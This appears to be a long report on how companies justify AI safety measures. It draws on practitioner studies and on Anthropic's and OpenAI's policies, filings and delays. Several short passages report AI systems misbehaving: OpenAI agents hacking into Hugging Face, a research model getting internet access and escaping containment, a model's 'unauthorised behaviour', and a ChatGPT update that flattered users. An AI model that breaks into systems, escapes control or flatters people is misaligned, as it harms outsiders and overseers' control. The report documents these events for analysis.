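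OpenAI had an early success of this kind with InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at the company described in 2022. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text from the internet, and the model often continued a user's request instead of carrying it out. To fix this, the researchers had about 40 contractors write examples of good answers and rank answers that the model produced. They then trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores to train GPT-3 further.

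Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have relied only on a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

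InstructGPT's training made the models worse on several standard tests of reading and translation. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing some of the original training back in. Even so, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers. It didn't need a moral argument for the change because customers wanted a model that did what they asked.

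The InstructGPT example is limited because the training mostly improved the behaviour that customers see and want, much like the half of the retailer's test that catches bad refunds. Protecting people other than the customer often means refusing the customer something, and when users asked for abusive text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did.

### What protection costs in speed, refusals and revenue

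In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured the costs of filters they had built, called constitutional classifiers, which check what users ask and what the model answers. The filters mainly guard against help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In an automated test, they cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points.

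For a company that spends 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, a 23.7% increase in that spending costs about 9.5 cents per dollar of revenue. If each extra refusal loses only the revenue from that request, refusals cost another 0.4 cents. They could cost far more, since a business may take all its work elsewhere after a refusal at a bad moment. The customers who pay these costs get almost none of the benefit.

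Engineering can lower these costs, however. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers described a newer version of the filters that used one-fortieth of the computation of their baseline design and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A manager who rejected the filters as too expensive in 2025 might accept them in 2026 just because they cost less. Anthropic sells the model that these filters protect, so an independent test of the costs would be useful.

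Other measures make models less accurate. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues reported in *Safety Tax* (2025) that safety training made models trained to reason step by step safer but worse at reasoning. Training on short refusals reduced both harmful answers and reasoning accuracy the most. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a developer can sometimes make reasoning easier to monitor for signs of misbehaviour by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, but the developer pays for more computing to get the same quality of answer.

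Users can also prefer a less safe product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their bad ideas, then began withdrawing it within days. The company later said the update had done well in small user trials before release, although some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. In experiments published the same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, even though the flattery made them less willing to repair a quarrel. A developer that removes flattery may therefore lose some usage, at least until the harm becomes public.

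### Whether business customers pay for safety

Businesses have stronger reasons than most individuals to want a reliable system, because they are responsible for what it does. Some buy protection. During 2025, several large security companies bought start-ups that defend AI systems against attacks and leaks, and evidently expected businesses to pay for this. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, for example, and Check Point bought Lakera. But the products mostly protect the business that installs them, so their sales are little evidence of demand for measures that protect outsiders.

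There seems to be no published study of what businesses will pay for two AI systems that differ only in how safe they are. Developers sometimes claim that safety sells, but Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, gave a different explanation for Anthropic's growth among business customers. It reported in mid-2025 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business use of language models because businesses choose models mainly for performance and Anthropic's were popular with programmers. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to publicise the growth but no obvious reason to play down safety as the cause.

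Consultancies that sell advice on responsible AI report much higher returns. In a 2025 PwC survey, about six in ten American executives said responsible AI improves return on investment and efficiency. EY surveyed 975 senior executives at large companies in 21 countries that year and reported that companies monitoring their AI systems in real time were 34% more likely to see revenue growth improve.

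PwC's figure is a count of opinions. Executives who have approved a programme are unlikely to say it was a waste of money, and few companies could separate its return from that of the AI it governs. EY's comparison between companies is more informative, but well-run companies may both monitor their systems and grow faster. In a hypothetical sample of 800 companies, 280 of the 400 well-run ones monitor their AI, as do 120 of the 400 badly run ones. Revenue growth improves at 75% of the well-run companies and 35% of the badly run ones, whether or not they monitor their AI. It therefore improves at 63% of the companies that monitor and 47% of those that don't. Companies that monitor are 34% more likely to see an improvement, as in EY's survey, even though monitoring has no effect on revenue in this example.

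## Interviews and surveys inside companies that build AI

The accuracy of a safety team's business case does not alone determine whether the team wins an argument. Most research on these arguments relies on interviews and surveys of the people who make them. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies dating up to August 2025. Only two ran controlled experiments, and more than 120 report that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. Staff describe small teams, short deadlines and budgets that belong to the product groups whose work they are supposed to check.

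Three-quarters of the studies report the same finding, but staff in most departments would say they need more people and more time. A small check on people outside the field also supports this finding. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a team at their company working on AI ethics or responsible AI.

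### Four reasons a company might listen

According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners see four main ways to win more support from their teams or leaders. They can reduce the effort the work takes, point to long-term profit and reputation, show that customers want it, or cite current and future laws.

The argument from long-term profit is the only one of the four that is mostly framing. An employee who says that trust and reputation will pay off in the long run often gives her manager no new information and doesn't change what anything costs. By contrast, a tool that halves the time a fairness test takes lowers the real cost of testing, and a new law changes incentives. Evidence of customer demand is information if the team didn't already have it. The review cites two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once staff could show that customers wanted explanations.

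In many of the studies, practitioners also said the profit argument was more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Some of the researchers describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or that chose only the ethical practices that suited their business.

These impressions have the same weakness as the surveys by Mayer and colleagues. Employees may save the profit argument for leaders who care about little else, and those leaders would do superficial work whatever reason they heard. None of the findings in the review comes from comparing similar companies that heard different arguments.

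Compliance arguments can also lead to superficial work. Practitioners told researchers that documentation often turns into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues also cite Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law, in which employers set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good conduct but did not change their practices. That seems at least as worrying as the evidence against the profit argument. But the review finds that companies often write policies and hire staff when they expect a law, so a compliance argument can work before enforcement begins.

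### What sixteen practitioners said had worked

Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 participants between July and September 2023. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products and four were managers or executives. Their 13 employers ranged from start-ups with fewer than 100 staff to companies with more than 50,000, in industries such as finance, health care and entertainment.

The table shows how many participants mentioned each reason for companies to do more. The counts come from the paper's lists, two of which also include a "participant 0" who doesn't exist.

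| Reason | Participants, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Fear of bad publicity | 16 |
| Usefulness to the product or the business | 14 |
| Legal compliance | 14 |
| Customers | 13 |
| Work that is easy to do | 9 |
| People who want to do right, or to be seen to | 9 |
| A chance to stand out from competitors that had retreated | 7 |

These numbers measure how often a subject came up, not how well an argument worked. The researchers also adapted their questions to each person's job, so someone who didn't mention customers may not have had the chance.

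Fear of bad publicity was the only reason everyone gave. Six participants found it useful to keep a list of other companies' public failures, and one of them called this the most effective thing they had done. Some used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Such a list combines a risk argument with a business case, because each entry describes both a harm and an embarrassed company. It also gives managers facts they may not have known. The retailer's employee could show her manager three chatbots that had invented refund policies, but if the manager then approved the test, the employee wouldn't know whether the manager wanted to protect customers or avoid bad publicity.

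Fear of bad publicity can also discourage safety work, or at least work that outsiders can see. One participant's company worked on responsible AI but wouldn't talk about it or release anything that would reveal it, in case journalists found fault. A company with this fear might agree to test its agent but refuse to publish the results.

Lawsuits can have a similar effect. One participant said that even a weak lawsuit can frighten a company, because it may have to hand over embarrassing documents. The participant also said that companies are sometimes unsure whether doing safety work creates legal risk. A manager might reasonably worry that a test report describing a fault she hadn't fixed would look worse in court than no report.

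Seven participants said that companies which had mistreated or cut their responsible AI teams gave others a reason to set themselves apart. One added that a smaller company can compete with the largest ones more easily on responsibility than on generative AI, which takes enormous computing power. This competitive argument favours safety, but it depends on rivals doing badly. Another participant said that nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough. Without an agreed standard, a company can look good by keeping one ethics employee when a rival has just dismissed its whole team.

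Moral arguments also had some support. One participant said they often worked. Others tied responsible AI to something their company already claimed to value. For example, if the chief executive had just written to everyone about rigour and quality, an employee could present responsible AI in those terms. Another participant found the subject easier to raise after the company made putting users first an official value. This fits the surveys by Mayer and colleagues, in which moral language worked best when employees linked it to the organisation's own values.

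### Debt, numbers and paperwork

One participant argued for safety work using the idea of "ethical debt", modelled on "technical debt", software engineers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The idea suits an engineering team because it presents safety work as ordinary maintenance. The employee also doesn't have to estimate the harm, only convince the team that someone will eventually have to fix the problem. But a team that expects to abandon the product in a year, or to get away with the fault, may not believe it will have to fix the problem.

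Three participants recommended combining a number with a story about a user. For example, an employee might report that an AI agent gave wrong refund advice in 4% of test conversations, then show her manager the agent's conversation with a woman whose kettle was faulty. Participants generally found stories easier to produce than numbers, and seven said they needed better ways to measure qualities such as fairness. The people who decide what to fund are often not technical. One participant said companies dislike entering areas where the work might either reduce or create risk.

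An employee may also need several versions of her argument. One participant adjusted a standard set of points for each audience, because a data scientist and someone who manages financial risk want different things. Another had met people who cared deeply about AI safety and could be persuaded to care about fairness, as long as nobody presented it as compliance.

Many tactics reduce or hide the inconvenience. Besides the participant who sold an internal review as quick and easy, Wang and colleagues describe the following:

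- One company uses "time-boxes". A team agrees to delay a release by a fixed number of weeks and has to show effort on responsible AI during that time. The team likes having a definite end date, but it can use up the weeks without fixing anything.
- One participant offers teams less compliance paperwork if they can show that they have considered the risks, and annoys other teams with forms.
- Five participants attach fairness work to changes that are happening anyway, such as a move to new hardware.

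Most of these tactics change what the company has to do as well as how the employee describes it. Offering to waive paperwork is an incentive, and a time-box turns an open-ended delay into a short one. The participant who offered to waive paperwork said their team tries to be "a steering wheel" rather than a gate, and accepted that it would never get the radical changes it wanted. An advocate who has to present a measure as low-cost has a reason to scale it back, and the reduced measure may protect fewer people. For the retailer, a two-day test would be easier to argue for than a two-week one but would probably miss more leaked addresses.

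Wang and colleagues asked about successes, which weakens all these accounts. Suppose an employee has tried the customer argument on twenty managers and persuaded four, and has tried the legal argument on five and persuaded three. If a researcher asks what has worked, the employee can recall more successes with the customer argument, although the legal argument had three times the success rate. Two of the three researchers also worked for a company in the responsible AI business. That probably helped them recruit participants, but it gave them a professional interest in concluding that companies can be persuaded.

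Employees can also get colleagues to work out their own reasons for adopting safety measures. Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organisations for *It is currently hodgepodge* and identified ten "value levers", creative activities that get colleagues talking about their values. A manager who has to say what could go wrong for customers may take her own answer more seriously than an employee's pitch. But these activities take time from people who are trying to release a product, and many of the practitioners in these studies struggled to get it.

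### Problems without a business reason

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, give the clearest account of what business arguments leave out. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at five business technology companies and three social media companies. The interviewees had little formal power over products. Before one important launch, a scientist heard that the product would ship in three months whatever the ethics team found.

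Participants got around this by arguing that the law required a change, that it would improve the product, or that it would end a public crisis. Ahlawat and colleagues found the legal argument the most effective. One participant said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can overrule any number of unhappy executives. This suggests that the argument depends largely on the lawyer's authority, and an engineer who used the same words might achieve far less.

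Some participants deliberately used the product argument to avoid debates about ethics. Others believed that an ethical product and a good product were the same. They were often right about problems such as invented answers, since customers don't want those either.

During a crisis, ethics teams briefly had more control. One engineer's method for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content during periods such as elections grew into a broader project. But people who worked on generative AI said that their companies had known before release about some of the faults that later made the news. Managers lacked a reason to act on this information before reporters found out.

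A product manager who worked on fairness said there is "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if it poses no near-term legal risk and fixing it would badly hurt the product's results. Work on problems that affect few people is also hard to justify, because companies often judge a project by the number of users it reaches. An engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but the team that owned the product objected that such a small amount of content wouldn't improve its main figures.

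The same reasoning could mislead the retailer. If leaked addresses affect one customer in 50,000 and slow replies affect everyone, a manager who thinks about product quality will fix the slow replies first. But a leaked address could seriously endanger a customer who is hiding from a violent partner.

Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that these arguments lead to a narrow "minimum viable ethics", named after the minimum viable product that software companies release early. But the problems it neglects might have received no attention under any argument, because the ethics teams had so little power. In that case, the arguments led to some improvements and did no harm.

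There is some evidence that these arguments had a downside. Participants said much of their teams' effort had moved to legal compliance, leaving less for other work, such as explaining AI decisions to users. One had worked on explanations before the team made that switch, and felt the company was now serving regulators and not the people who used its products. This resembles the crowding out of moral motives, except that compliance displaced other work, whether or not anyone's motives changed. The shift could also have happened without any argument, since the companies faced laws and would have needed staff to comply with them.

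### Who can say yes

The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed spent much of their time trying to persuade product managers, who control schedules and resources. One interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" because she thought the words were loaded. Instead, she told product teams she was there to help them make a better product, which she found everyone could support.

For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs. The managers tended to see their role as upholding standards set by senior leaders, and thought ethical decisions belonged to those leaders or to specialist teams. One assumed that colleagues must already have approved a tool as responsible. Another said that promotions depended on shipping products, so stopping a release could hold back someone's career.

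An employee who persuades a product manager may therefore secure only the measures that manager can carry out alone. In the survey, 47% of respondents said they had taken steps to protect data privacy when using generative AI, which can be as simple as checking what data they give a system. Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its faults. One in five had taken none of the listed actions.

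The survey also suggests that most people may need clearer guidance more than a better reason. While 77% said it wasn't clear what responsibility looks like, only 21% said their team had difficulty understanding whether or why responsible use was valuable. The retailer's manager might already agree that testing is worthwhile but not know which tests to order. A one-page plan with a pass mark for each risk might then achieve more than any of the five pitches.

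Smith and colleagues also found that all eight practices in the survey were more common where respondents reported committed leaders, responsible AI principles or a policy on generative AI. Across the practices, the odds ratios ranged from 1.94 to 4.42 for leadership commitment, from 1.83 to 7.06 for principles and from 2.20 to 14.44 for policies.

The paper's statement that some practices become up to fourteen times more likely confuses odds with probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). A 20% probability is odds of 0.25, and an odds ratio of 2 would raise that to 0.5, a probability of 33%. If 20% of people did adversarial testing without a policy, fourteen times as many would be 280%, which is impossible.

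The table converts four of the odds ratios into percentages. The result depends on how common the practice was to begin with, so each conversion uses an assumed starting percentage.

| Condition and practice | Odds ratio | Assumed share without the condition | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, protecting data privacy | 1.83 | 40% | 55% |
| Principles, taking responsible AI training | 7.06 | 25% | 70% |
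| Policy, auditing AI tools | 2.20 | 20% | 35% |
| Policy, adversarial testing | 14.44 | 5% | 43% |

The survey can't show that policies and principles caused these differences, though the effects would be large if they did. A company that already runs adversarial tests on its own systems may later write a policy that says so. Employees often learn about their company's principles in training, so those who took it would be more likely to report both training and principles. The researchers adjusted for company size and industry, but not for how much a company cared about safety beforehand. The largest ratio is also uncertain because only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing.

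Not all the respondents were people whom ethics staff try to persuade. Only about half described themselves as product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. People could take part if they used a chatbot at work, so many belonged to companies that deploy AI but don't develop it. Google funded the study, though the finding that individual staff need more support from their leaders isn't especially flattering to large technology companies.

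If committed leaders do make the difference, the important argument is the one that persuades them, which the survey didn't cover. Wang and colleagues heard a few accounts of what motivates leaders. One chief executive became interested after attending an academic conference on fairness in AI. Another participant thought executives worry about their own reputations as well as the company's. These accounts suggest that leaders' motives can be quite personal, and an employee several levels below may never learn them.

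### The risk of speaking up

Raising a safety problem can harm an employee's career, which affects the arguments she chooses. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics or had studied it closely. One said that calling loudly for a product to slow down was risky, because the company had no regular process for doing so. Another had started his company's work on AI ethics and later left. He expected to be the one to discover a serious fault just before or after a launch, and saw nothing to protect him if he had to report it publicly.

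Several participants thought speaking up was more dangerous for people from marginalised groups, who often feel most obliged to do it. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported. Frequent reorganisations also made the work harder by breaking up relationships that advocates had spent months building; one intern had three bosses in three months.

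An employee in this position has good reason to say that she wants to improve the product, even if she thinks a moral argument would be more persuasive. She loses little if a manager rejects her idea for a better product, but she may make an enemy if he rejects her accusation that the product is morally wrong. Business arguments may therefore be popular partly because they are safer for the speaker, in which case their popularity would be poor evidence of how well they work.

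An employee who makes a business argument for a safety measure has to prove it. One intern, at a company that made its money by keeping people on its platform, had the job of showing that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence strong enough to show this, and the company's default was to keep pursuing engagement. An employee who called the harm wrong would have been making a different argument, but not necessarily a more successful one.

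### How builders of AI agents reason

Listeners also have their own reasons, which *From Values to Frameworks* examined among people who develop, market or sell AI agents. The researcher gave 11 of them three invented cases. In the first, a sales agent used pushy but legal tactics. In the second, a scheduling agent gave more work to men, younger people and people without children. In the third, a purchasing agent chose suppliers with lower emissions, which raised a customer's costs.

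Most participants rarely weighed values such as fairness and privacy, although the researcher had expected them to and had designed the cases to require no legal knowledge. Many reasoned instead from legal standards, company policy or business practice, and one software engineer argued that responsibility lies with the people who use a tool. Others made openly moral arguments, including a product manager who said that something can be wrong without being illegal.

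Most participants kept to one style of reasoning from case to case. One product manager who usually thought about customers made a moral argument only when it also served the long-term interests of customers and the company. If real decisions work the same way, an employee would do well to find out how her manager reasons before choosing how to argue for a safety measure. A compliance argument would suit a manager who asks what the law says, but one who reasons morally might see it as an excuse for doing the minimum.

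Eleven half-hour interviews are limited evidence for this conclusion. The researcher sorted the answers without a second person to check them, and at least one classification looks inconsistent. The paper quotes an engineering manager as an example of reasoning about design, then describes the same manager as always focused on customers. Participants were explaining their opinions about hypothetical cases, and nobody tried to change their minds. In the experiment by Lee, Larsen and colleagues, reading about the law raised managers' concern for safety but also reduced their plans to use AI, so an argument in a manager's preferred style could still lead to the wrong decision.

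### The missing frontier developers

The companies that build the most advanced models barely appear in this research. Deng and colleagues note that most of the studies they reviewed concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict or classify, and they call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, when companies had much less experience with generative AI and the European Union had not adopted its AI Act.

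Staff at a frontier developer may respond to different arguments than staff at a retailer. Some joined because they worry about catastrophic accidents, so a risk argument that would puzzle a retailer might be familiar to them. But a month's delay could also cost their company far more. A tactic such as the time-box might work on a team adding a chatbot to a website and fail on one that expects a rival to release a better model next week. The interviews can't show which difference matters more.

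Getting better evidence will be difficult. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four interviewees refused to be recorded. Wang and colleagues let all participants read a draft before submission and left out each person's job. An employee who had argued against releasing a frontier model and lost would be easier to identify than most of these people, since only a few companies build such models and each releases only a few a year.

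## Public records of how leading AI developers justify safety measures

Few researchers have interviewed staff at the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but those companies explain many of their decisions in policies, essays and filings. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more of these explanations than most. A company's public reason for a safety measure may not be the real one, since customers, recruits, investors and regulators will read it. Each decision was also made only once, with one set of reasons, so we can't tell what effect a different argument would have had.

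### The race to the top

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. They hoped that a careful company could succeed commercially and lead its rivals to take similar care. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this idea a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as making safety something AI companies compete on.

Amodei explains how this is supposed to work in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, the competitive disadvantage is more than a matter of framing, because rivals that ignore the practice lose staff.

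The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, however, and he told the recruits what to say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the tactic but worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. He also objects that Anthropic draws rivals into a race to build more powerful AI while drawing them into a race for safety.

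Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an early attempt to start such a race. Under the policy, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. In February, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and encourage other companies to write similar policies. It judged that both had happened. It had built filters against weapons-related requests at what it called reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months".

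Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. The British government had also asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic gave the other companies a model to copy, but they might have written something similar without it.

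In a more recent case, rivalry both spread a safety measure and limited it. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same commitment. OpenAI had its own reasons to do so, because in July its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

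In November, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that its AI development was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish called this evidence proprietary and said it could have helped competitors speed up their research. Withholding it for that reason protects Anthropic's business, but it also serves safety for anyone who wants AI research to go more slowly. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more, and without the evidence they can't check METR's conclusion.

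### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its public prospectus, called an S-1, on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. It devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Shareholders can sue a company that omits a serious risk from its prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to list every way that safety might hurt its profits. Anthropic may therefore have been franker about costs in the filing than it would be in an essay, but the filing doesn't show how likely Anthropic thought each risk was.

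Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, points out. In an earlier draft, Anthropic said that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on it were unclear. It also said it needed a steady stream of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that the draft gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had separately said that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing during a sample week in July.

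Amodei had sounded more confident a year earlier. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his argument that Anthropic's commercial success came from its safety work, because businesses want models that are easy to understand and control. Both statements could be true, since customers benefit from some safeguards but not others.

The filing also contains a business case for safety. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any leading AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. This shared risk gives Anthropic a financial reason to help its rivals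 become safer, perhaps by publishing its methods, but it also means that rivals get some of the benefit of safeguards that only Anthropic pays for.

Other parts of the filing present faster AI development as good for safety. In The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Reuters reporters who read the draft describe as paradoxical Anthropic's claim that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. Powerful models can help with safety research, but a company that accepts this argument can describe almost any spending on capabilities as a contribution to safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. Amodei had warned in his September essay that such self-improvement could outpace people's ability to control AI.

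### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to pause if it couldn't. It dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls that commitment the only one that really bound the company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cites a "collective action problem" as its explanation. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals: tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous,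 politicians had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest security measures might be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models and sets public goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It has also made some promises that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI adopted a different kind of condition in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

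| What happens | Whose policy | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI (2025) | It may adjust its own safeguards |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model | Anthropic (2026) | It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Anthropic (2026) | It will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
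| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Anthropic (2026) | It will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before weakening a safeguard, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce that it was weakening the safeguard, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit the damage the clause could do, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met most of them.

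The strongest argument for such a clause is that a careless rival can make a safeguard less useful. If anyone can get help with a weapon from another company's model, a filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm, which lowers H in the decision rule. But the argument doesn't work for every safeguard. If a rival's agents start breaking into other companies' computers, OpenAI's own agents remain just as dangerous, and removing their safeguards would lead to more break-ins.

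Anthropic's promises favor more safety, but their conditions may rarely be met. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a clear lead. The promise to match careful rivals applies only if all of them are careful. If there were four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong measures, all four would have them only 41% of the time. None of the promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless competitor, which is when the pressure to weaken safety measures is likely to be greatest.

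The company can still choose to delay in that situation, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced such a delay. Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models against theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI.

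Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that he called six weeks a substantial concession. If Anthropic is three months ahead of an American rival, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. If it is six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, six weeks is about 12% to 23% of that lead.

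The training delay may affect the world much less than it affects Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and its rivals didn't stop training, so the delay could set Anthropic back considerably while barely slowing the field. The models of racing firms predict roughly the same result when one company slows down alone. The estimate doesn't cover what Anthropic's staff might achieve with the extra time, such as preventing a theft.

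Tech Trenches makes two further criticisms. The first is that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month, and had described the delay as a business risk before announcing it as an act of caution. The second is that outsiders hadn't seen the original schedule, so they can't verify the delay. The blogger thinks there probably was one, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

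Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Investors may have liked the delay or taken it as a sign that the company was confident in its next model, but some funds also had to buy the shares because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that evening. A rise is weak evidence in any case, since share prices also rose when companies announced executive incentive plans that they never used.

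Anthropic says it has made larger sacrifices. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. He presents the decision as a choice that fitted the company's mission, and it is hard to describe it as an attempt to stay competitive.

### OpenAI's looser limits and new controls

OpenAI has given a moral reason for relaxing a safeguard. On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that the company had restricted ChatGPT out of concern for users' mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said OpenAI now had better tools for handling the serious risks and would relax most of the restrictions. Starting in December, it would also allow erotica for age-verified users, under a principle of treating "adult users like adults".

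Altman's argument combined respect for users' choices with a business case, since people are more likely to keep using a product they enjoy. He didn't blame competitors, although xAI had released a flirtatious AI companion that July. OpenAI missed its December date for erotica, and Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said she expected the feature in early 2026. The decision to allow erotica shows that moral arguments don't always favour more protection. A manager who believes that adults should decide for themselves can sincerely oppose a limit that another sees as a duty to vulnerable users.

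A year later OpenAI added restrictions and explained them in terms of risk. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models test the barriers that contain them, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also make an evidence-based argument that a model is safe and pass a review before moving it from research to internal use, and again before release.

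OpenAI lost 11 days of frontier training to the pause. During that time, it also halted the release of the finished GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance what the model could do against its unauthorised behaviour. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that the model had done badly in safety evaluations. By November, OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

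OpenAI already knew the danger was possible because its own systems had escaped. The Hugging Face break-in had also brought heavy publicity and the threat of new laws. A pause after an incident is therefore weak evidence of whether a risk argument would have worked before one. The practitioners Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described something similar at other companies, where managers acted on known faults only after those faults became news.

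### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's conflict with the US Department of Defense is the clearest case of a developer losing business over a limit on how customers use its product. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Amodei justified the first limit on grounds of risk, arguing that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the second on moral grounds, arguing that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

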